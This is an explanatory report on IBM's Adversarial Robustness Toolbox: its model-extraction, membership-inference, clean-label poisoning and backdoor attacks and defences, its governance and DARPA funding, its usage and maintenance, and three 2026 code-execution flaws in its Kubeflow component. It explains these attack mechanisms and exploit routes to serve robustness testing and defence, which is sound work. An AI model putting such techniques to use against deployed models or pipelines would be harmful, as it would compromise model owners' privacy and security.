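According to the project's own notes, ART covered evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference before version 1.4, which IBM Research presented in 2020 as the first version to do so. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.1.0* introduces extraction attacks and defences. Its *ART 1.3.0* adds the first inference attacks and already describes ART as covering all four threats. IBM may have been comparing version 1.4 with version 1.0, which it had released a year before.

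One of the two extraction attacks in version 1.1.0 was Copycat CNN, which Correia-Silva and colleagues had published in 2018. The attacker sends unlabelled images to the victim model, then trains a new network on those images, using the victim's predictions as labels. The images don't need to come from the victim's training data or even show the same kinds of object. In ART's version, the user supplies the victim model and sets how many predictions to steal, according to the *art.attacks.extraction* documentation. The default is one, so a realistic test needs a much higher setting.

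The other, Functionally Equivalent Extraction, is meant to produce an exact copy rather than an imitation, but works only on small networks with two dense layers and ReLU activations. The output of such a network changes in straight lines, with a bend wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. An attacker can use carefully chosen queries to find these bends and work out the weights from them. Version 1.2.0 added a third extraction attack, KnockoffNets.

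ART's defences against extraction change the model's output so that each answer reveals less. They can add random noise, hide low scores, distort the scores with a function called a reverse sigmoid, or return only the predicted class. But the Copycat CNN attack uses only the predicted class by default, so defences that leave that class unchanged should do little to stop it. These defences make more sense against attacks that rely on exact scores.

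### Learning about the training data

ART has three kinds of inference attack:

- Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.
- Attribute inference starts with a record that was in the training data and tries to fill in a missing value, such as a person's salary, from the other values and the model's output.
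- Model inversion reconstructs a typical input for each class. IBM's example recovered recognisable images of the ten digits from a digit classifier.

Model inversion produces something close to an average, so it is most worrying when a class corresponds to one person, as in face recognition.

Membership inference works because a model is often more confident about records it was trained on. In the basic form, the attacker trains a second model to distinguish the target's outputs on training records from its outputs on new ones. This requires examples of both, which an outsider may not have. Version 1.9.0 therefore added tools for shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data as stand-ins for the target, knowing which records went into each. If the attacker has no similar data, ART can generate artificial records by repeatedly changing them and keeping the changes that raise the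 target's confidence.

Version 1.8.0 added a membership inference attack that works even when the model hides its confidence scores. The attack measures how much a record must change before the predicted label changes, and treats the records that need the most change as likely members of the training data.

### IBM's test on census records

To show how users could test privacy defences, IBM Research ran membership inference against a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The forest was trained on Adult, a set of American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. IBM tested one undefended model and four with defences.

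Two of the defended models used anonymised data. The technique, $k$-anonymity, makes each record indistinguishable from at least $k-1$ others, for example by replacing an exact age with an age range. IBM used $k = 50$ and the stronger $k = 100$, with a method that chooses the ranges to preserve the model's accuracy.

The other two used differential privacy, which adds randomness during training to limit the influence of any one record. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in a single record, a training method $M$ must satisfy

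$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set of possible results $S$. This $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter and has nothing to do with an attacker's perturbation budget. IBM used $\varepsilon = 10$ and the stronger $\varepsilon = 1$. At 1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, so the formal guarantee is very weak, even if the added noise defeats a particular attack.

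IBM Research reported that the defences reduced the attack's accuracy, its precision (the share of suspected members who really were members) and its recall (the share of members it found). The forest's accuracy on new records was 0.81 with $k = 100$ and 0.79 with $\varepsilon = 1$.

IBM described the loss of accuracy as minimal, but about 76% of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts this for everyone has an accuracy of about 0.76. An accuracy of 0.79 is only slightly better, and a bank choosing between these defences would want to know how many high earners each model still identifies.

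Both defences came from separate IBM software that works with ART. At this stage, ART mainly supplied the attacks used to measure the risk. Later versions of ART added more privacy tools, including a private training method in version 1.13.0 and SHAPr in version 1.14.0, which estimates the membership risk of each training record.

### Poisoning without false labels

A person who checks the training data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label attacks avoid this by leaving every label correct. In the feature collision attack that ART added in version 1.3.0, the attacker chooses a target image $t$ that the model should misclassify and an ordinary image $b$ from the desired wrong class. The attacker then looks for a poisoned image $x$ that minimises

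$$\|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

where $f$ gives the network's internal representation of an image and $\beta$ balances the two aims. The result looks like $b$, and so deserves its label, but the network represents it almost as it represents $t$. Training on $x$ then tends to pull $t$ into the wrong class.

A single poisoned image may not be enough if the network's representations change during training. Bullseye Polytope uses several, arranged so that the target lies at the centre of the group. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.6.1* lists an extension that does this at several layers, to make the attack work better when the victim trains the whole network. The gradient matching attack in version 1.10.0 instead alters training images so that learning from them pushes the model in the same direction as learning the wrong answer for the target. ART's Sleeper Agent attack uses the same idea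 to plant a backdoor.

Activation clustering addressed false labels, so ART needed other defences. Version 1.9.0 added Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among their predictions. Each added poisoned example can affect only one model. If 50 models vote 35 to 15, an attacker who adds nine examples can at most narrow the result to 26 to 24. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

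### Speech, objects and files

Speech recognition, one of the extensions that IBM had promised at the launch, arrived in version 1.4.0, with an attack that hides its changes beneath sounds already audible in the recording. Object detection had come one version earlier. Attackers can make a detector miss an object as well as mislabel it. The DPatch attack places a patch in the picture that the detector focuses on, so it fails to find objects elsewhere. Version 1.14.0 added four poisoning attacks, which can make a detector mislabel one object or all of them, report objects that are not there, or miss real ones.

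Version 1.7.0 added an attack on malware detectors. The altered program must still run, so the attack changes parts of the file that don't affect the program's behaviour, such as unused space or extra bytes at the end.

### From attacks to guarantees

Some later additions help measure robustness. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.5.0* adds security curves, which plot a model's accuracy against the perturbation budget, and a check for defences that merely hide the gradient.

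Version 1.13.0 added interval bound propagation, which gives a guarantee without running an attack. It replaces each input with the range of values that the attacker could choose and calculates the resulting range at every layer. For a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, a range with centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ becomes

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

In the three-input model from the worked example of the fast gradient sign method, the score was 0.2 and the absolute weights added up to 3.5. With a budget of 0.05, the score must stay between 0.025 and 0.375, which is always positive, so no attack within that budget can change the answer. With a budget of 0.1, the range is −0.15 to 0.55, so the guarantee fails.

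For this one-layer model the range is exact. In a deep network, the ranges usually grow much wider than the values an attacker could produce, so an ordinary network may get no guarantee even if it is robust. Version 1.14.0 therefore added a training method that combines these ranges with adversarial training. A guarantee also doesn't mean the answer is correct. ART's Shadow Attack, from version 1.3.0, makes large but natural-looking changes that can produce a wrong answer with a valid-looking guarantee.

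Trusted-AI's *ART 1.20.0* adds GREAT Score, which uses images from a generative model to estimate a model's overall robustness. It also adds support for version 8 and later of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. In June 2026, the latest release was still 1.20.1, which the download tracker pepy.tech dates to 7 July 2025.

### How even is the coverage?

ART's first release had seven attacks. By 2026, it had 74 attacks and 37 defences. An older Linux Foundation page lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. If the counts are comparable, attacks have nearly doubled since then, while defences have grown by about a quarter. IBM, however, originally promoted ART for its focus on defence.

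Most of ART's attacks are evasion attacks, while its three extraction attacks all date from versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0. Poisoning and inference have received more attention since then. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance across the field in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. Most of the 28 tools they examined focus on evasion and deep learning, and support for language models is more limited.

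PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* describes the library as supporting "all data types" and gives images, tables, audio and video as examples. The examples do not include text, which IBM had promised in 2018 to support.

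## Who has governed, funded and used ART, and is it still maintained?

The Linux Foundation has hosted ART since 2020, but IBM's researchers still lead its development. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has paid for some of their work. ART is still popular, but its development has slowed. One of its components also has three serious security flaws that became known in May 2026.

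### From IBM to the Linux Foundation

In June 2020, IBM donated ART to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organisation for AI projects, now called LF AI & Data. It also donated two related toolkits: AI Fairness 360, which detects bias in models, and AI Explainability 360, which helps people understand models' decisions. Some accounts date the donation to July, but LF AI & Data itself dates ART's arrival to June. The formal transfer took longer, and in late September LF AI (2020) announced that its Technical Advisory Council had approved the three projects and that the legal work was complete.

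ART joined the foundation at the incubation stage, the entry level for projects. The foundation provided programme management, legal services and marketing, and promised "vendor-neutral" governance, meaning no single company would control ART. It later promoted ART to the graduate stage because the project was widely adopted, received steady contributions from several organisations, and had open, documented governance. ART had also earned a good-practice badge from the Open Source Security Foundation. Graduation made ART eligible for a voting seat on the council.

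Owotogbe and colleagues date the graduation to February 2022, but the foundation dates it to December 2021 in its statistics. The most likely explanation is that the council decided in December and the foundation announced the result in February.

IBM kept a good deal of practical control because it employs the people who do the work. Beat Buesser of IBM Research led the project when it graduated and took ART's seat on the council. IBM Research describes ART's development after the donation as led by its own team. ART's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so another group could continue without IBM, but it would need people who know the library well. On 24 October 2026, the Linux Foundation's LFX Insights counted only three active maintainers with the right to merge changes.

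### What did DARPA pay for?

IBM released ART in April 2018, before DARPA announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in February 2019, so GARD did not fund ART from the start. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set a deadline in April 2019. The programme's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists ART among the tools that its researchers "generated", but DARPA (2021) acknowledged that ART was "originally developed outside of the GARD program". Bruce Draper, who managed GARD at the time, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme had taken IBM's existing library and "made it better".

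DARPA started GARD because existing defences stopped the attacks their designers had in mind but failed against others. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set out three objectives: a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and a testbed for measuring them. Research would begin with images and move on to video, audio and systems that combine several sensors.

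About 15 organisations took part. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team, in an effort planned to last four years from April 2020. Five other partners produced the programme's public tools:

- IBM worked on ART.
- Two Six Technologies, a defence contractor, worked with IBM and MITRE on testing and evaluation, including a test platform called Armory.
- MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, supplied datasets and test scenarios.
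- Google Research wrote tutorials and a set of deliberately broken defences, on which researchers could practise finding faults.
- The University of Chicago also contributed to the collection.

DARPA partly funded ART under contract HR001120C0013, according to ART's PyPI page, which doesn't give the amount. In the Pentagon's numbering system, the "20" stands for the 2020 fiscal year. Consistent with that date, Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing* lists IBM among the participants in April 2020. DARPA's money therefore seems to have arrived between one and a half and two and a half years after ART's release. Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM told VentureBeat that the money was for maintaining and extending the library.

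In an interview for Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, Draper said that university partners had developed most of the algorithms that GARD supplied through ART. DARPA's influence on ART's direction is harder to determine. ART gained speech recognition in 2020 and object tracking in 2021, which fits GARD's plan to move beyond images, but IBM had already promised speech support at ART's launch in 2018.

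Draper's hopes for ART depended on its common interface. He did not think anyone would find a permanent defence, because attackers would always look for a way round it. But if most developers used ART, researchers could answer each new attack with a defence that everyone could quickly install. This was a more modest aim than the programme's name suggests. In 2019 his predecessor, Hava Siegelmann, had said that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived".

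### How Armory uses ART

Draper described ART as a tool for developers, who want to build a robust system, and Armory as a tool for test engineers, who have to judge a system that someone else may have built. ART provides attacks, but users choose the data, settings and software versions, so two people can test the same defence and get different results. Armory makes these choices explicit and repeatable.

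A tester describes the evaluation in a configuration file and starts it with the command `armory run`. Armory launches a container, a self-contained software environment, on the tester's computer or in the cloud. It loads the model and dataset, applies an attack to the data and runs the evaluation on the result. Two Six Labs' *Getting Started* says the attack usually comes from Armory or directly from ART.

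Armory defines its attacks and defences as subclasses of ART's. A subclass is code that inherits the functions of another piece of code and can add to or replace them. An Armory attack therefore has the same `generate` function as the ART attack it is based on, and the tester can swap one attack for another without changing the rest of the evaluation. Armory also relies on ART to connect models to the attacks. Using ART saved Armory's developers from rewriting dozens of attacks, but a weak implementation in ART can make a model look robust in Armory.

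### HEART, the version for military testers

IBM has also built the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART) with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to the presentation *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, HEART focuses on military uses such as drones and surveillance. It also follows open-source standards that make it easier to combine adversarial robustness tests with other evaluations. For example, a test engineer may have to report both how well a drone's object detector works in ordinary conditions and how easily an adversarial patch can fool it.

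HEART is an extension with its own code repository, and IBM continues to offer ART separately for general use.

### How many people use ART?

In the graduation announcement, Animesh Singh of IBM, who co-chaired the foundation's committee on trusted AI, listed organisations that had adopted ART or whose staff had contributed to it. They included Intel, General Motors, Microsoft and several universities. The list doesn't separate adopters from contributors, so it doesn't show whether General Motors, for example, used ART. The clearest evidence of use is software that depends on ART, such as Armory and HEART. Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft also said that Counterfit, the company's tool for testing the security of AI systems, builds on frameworks like ART.

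The most widely quoted measure of ART's popularity is its number of stars on GitHub, the site where its developers work. A star works like a public bookmark. People can star a project without installing it, and they rarely remove the star when they stop using the project. Older projects have also had more time to collect stars. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore treat stars as a sign of public interest, not of use, much of which happens inside companies and can't be seen from outside.

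The figures for the 28 tools were collected on 21 January 2026. The table compares ART with the two older libraries that were its main rivals at launch.

| | ART | CleverHans | Foolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stars | 5,784 | 6,402 | 2,936 |
| New stars in 2019 | 614 | 972 | 501 |
| New stars in 2025 | 837 | 221 | 151 |
| Contributors | 109 | 108 | 32 |
| Commits (recorded changes to the code) | 13,057 | 3,203 | 1,711 |
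| Year of last commit | 2025 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Mean days to close an issue | 173 | 80 | 149 |

CleverHans has the most stars of the 28 tools, even though nobody had changed its main code since 2023. New stars are a better measure of interest than total stars, and by that measure interest in ART has grown while interest in its rivals has faded.

Downloads are closer to a measure of use. In October 2020, Buesser and Mathieu Sinn told the foundation's council that ART had more than 1,000 downloads a week, according to the slides in LF AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (2020). In June 2026, pepy.tech counted 27,716 downloads in 30 days, or about 6,500 a week. The recent figure includes downloads by automated systems, which may reinstall a library every time a developer changes some code, so the number of people using ART is certainly much smaller.

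Counts of contributors vary even more. The foundation reported 343 when ART graduated, three times as many as Owotogbe and colleagues found four years later. In October 2026, LFX Insights listed contributors from 126 organisations, which is more than the number of people the study counted. The foundation probably counts anyone who reports a problem or comments on one, while the study seems to count only people who have changed the code. Many organisations have therefore had some contact with ART, but far fewer have helped write it.

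### Is ART still maintained?

Owotogbe and colleagues classed a tool as active if its main branch had received at least one commit in the 180 days before they collected their data, or since 25 July 2025. ART was one of only five active tools among the 28. Another 22 were inactive, and the owners of the remaining one had archived its repository, making it read-only.

The rule is easy to apply consistently but crude. It counts a project as active after a single small correction, and counts a finished tool as inactive even if it still works perfectly. ART's latest release came a few weeks too early to count, so ART counted as active only because of later commits.

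ART, whose first commit was in 2017, has lasted unusually long. The study estimates that half of such tools become inactive within about three years of their first commit (it gives both 2.89 and 3.39 years).

But other figures show a slowdown. ART's developers closed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 2021, 165 from 2023 and only 60 from 2024. The study shows none for any tool in 2025, so the data for that year is probably missing. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that research software often declines when its funding ends. This may partly explain the slowdown, since Intel's part of GARD was due to finish in 2024. However, ART's pull requests had begun to fall by 2022, when GARD was still running.

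Users who report a problem may also have to wait a long time. Across 903 closed issues, ART took an average of 173 days to close each one. The other four active tools averaged less than 52 days, but they are much smaller and had far fewer issues. A few very old issues can raise an average a lot, so ART's typical wait may be shorter, but the average also leaves out issues that are still open.

By June 2026, ART was about to fail the study's test. The aggregator opentrain.ai dated the last change uploaded to ART's repository to 12 December 2025, 180 days earlier. The latest release was 11 months old, though ART had averaged about one release every five weeks over its history, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

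In October 2026, LFX Insights still labelled ART "active", a category it defines by consistent commits, responsive maintainers and regular releases. But it also reported a median response time of 30 days and a health score of 43 out of 65, lowered by the pace of development. ART therefore seems to be lightly maintained, and users can't count on quick fixes or support for new frameworks.

### The security flaws of 2026

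On 12 May 2026, the US government's vulnerability database published three flaws in ART versions up to and including 1.20.1. All three are in ART's component for Kubeflow, an open-source system that runs machine-learning jobs as automated pipelines. The component lets a pipeline test a model's robustness as one of its steps. Each flaw could let an attacker run any code on the computer doing the test.

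Two of the flaws come from `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. NIST's *CVE-2026-31230 Detail* (2026) describes a script that uses `eval` to read the shape of the model's input and the range of valid values. If a user enters "(1, 28, 28)", `eval` turns the text into three numbers, but it will also run a command to delete files or start another program. NIST's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) describes the same mistake in the settings for the loss function and the optimiser.

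The other flaw is in how ART's component loads model files. PyTorch can save models in Python's Pickle format, which can store instructions as well as numbers, so opening a malicious file can run code that it contains. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting guards against this, but the component does not use it. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an attacker could put a malicious file in the storage that the pipeline reads, or change the model's identifier so that the pipeline loads a different file. This is a particular problem for a testing tool because people often test models they don't yet trust.

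These three flaws put anyone at risk who runs the Kubeflow component with settings or model files that someone else can control, for example on a platform shared by several teams. They should not affect someone who imports ART into their own script and never uses the component.

Severity ratings for the three flaws differ. releasealert.dev scores all three at 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". *CVE-2026-31228* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the same score for the flaw in the loss and optimiser settings. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, rates all three one level lower, as "high".

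Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), last updated on 8 July, lists no corrected version for the model-loading flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026) and *CVE-2026-31230* (2026), updated on 22 June and 5 July, list none for the two `eval` flaws. Upgrading to 1.20.1 does not help, because it has the same flaws. The safest course is to stop using the component. Teams that need it can correct the code themselves, or at least restrict who can change the pipeline's settings and the stored models.

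### Does ART cover large language models?

ART was not designed for testing chatbots, and its published description does not mention language models. In their October 2020 roadmap, Buesser and Sinn renewed the launch promise of text support and scheduled it for version 1.6 in March 2021, but the description still does not include text. In 2023 Baracaldo said IBM would soon add models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with captions but does not hold conversations.

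Part of the difficulty is technical, because most of ART's evasion attacks rely on small numerical changes, which can't be made to a word. Success is also harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label changes, which a program can check immediately. An attack on a chatbot may succeed when the reply contains dangerous instructions or someone's private data, so a test program has to evaluate the text of the reply. ART's standard classifier wrapper returns a score for each class, which doesn't help with that evaluation.

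One of the best-known tools for testing language models, garak, sends a model many prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and runs detectors on the replies. It is a more natural choice than ART for testing a chatbot, but ART is better suited to classifiers, object detectors and speech recognisers. Some of ART's methods could still be useful for text. For example, activation clustering found poisoned film reviews in IBM's original experiments.

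Only three of the 28 tools in the repository study were made mainly for large language models, and they have not necessarily been better maintained than ART. PromptBench, which tests how altered prompts affect models, gained 1,386 stars in 2023, more than ART gained in any year from 2019 to 2025, but its owners had archived it by January 2026.
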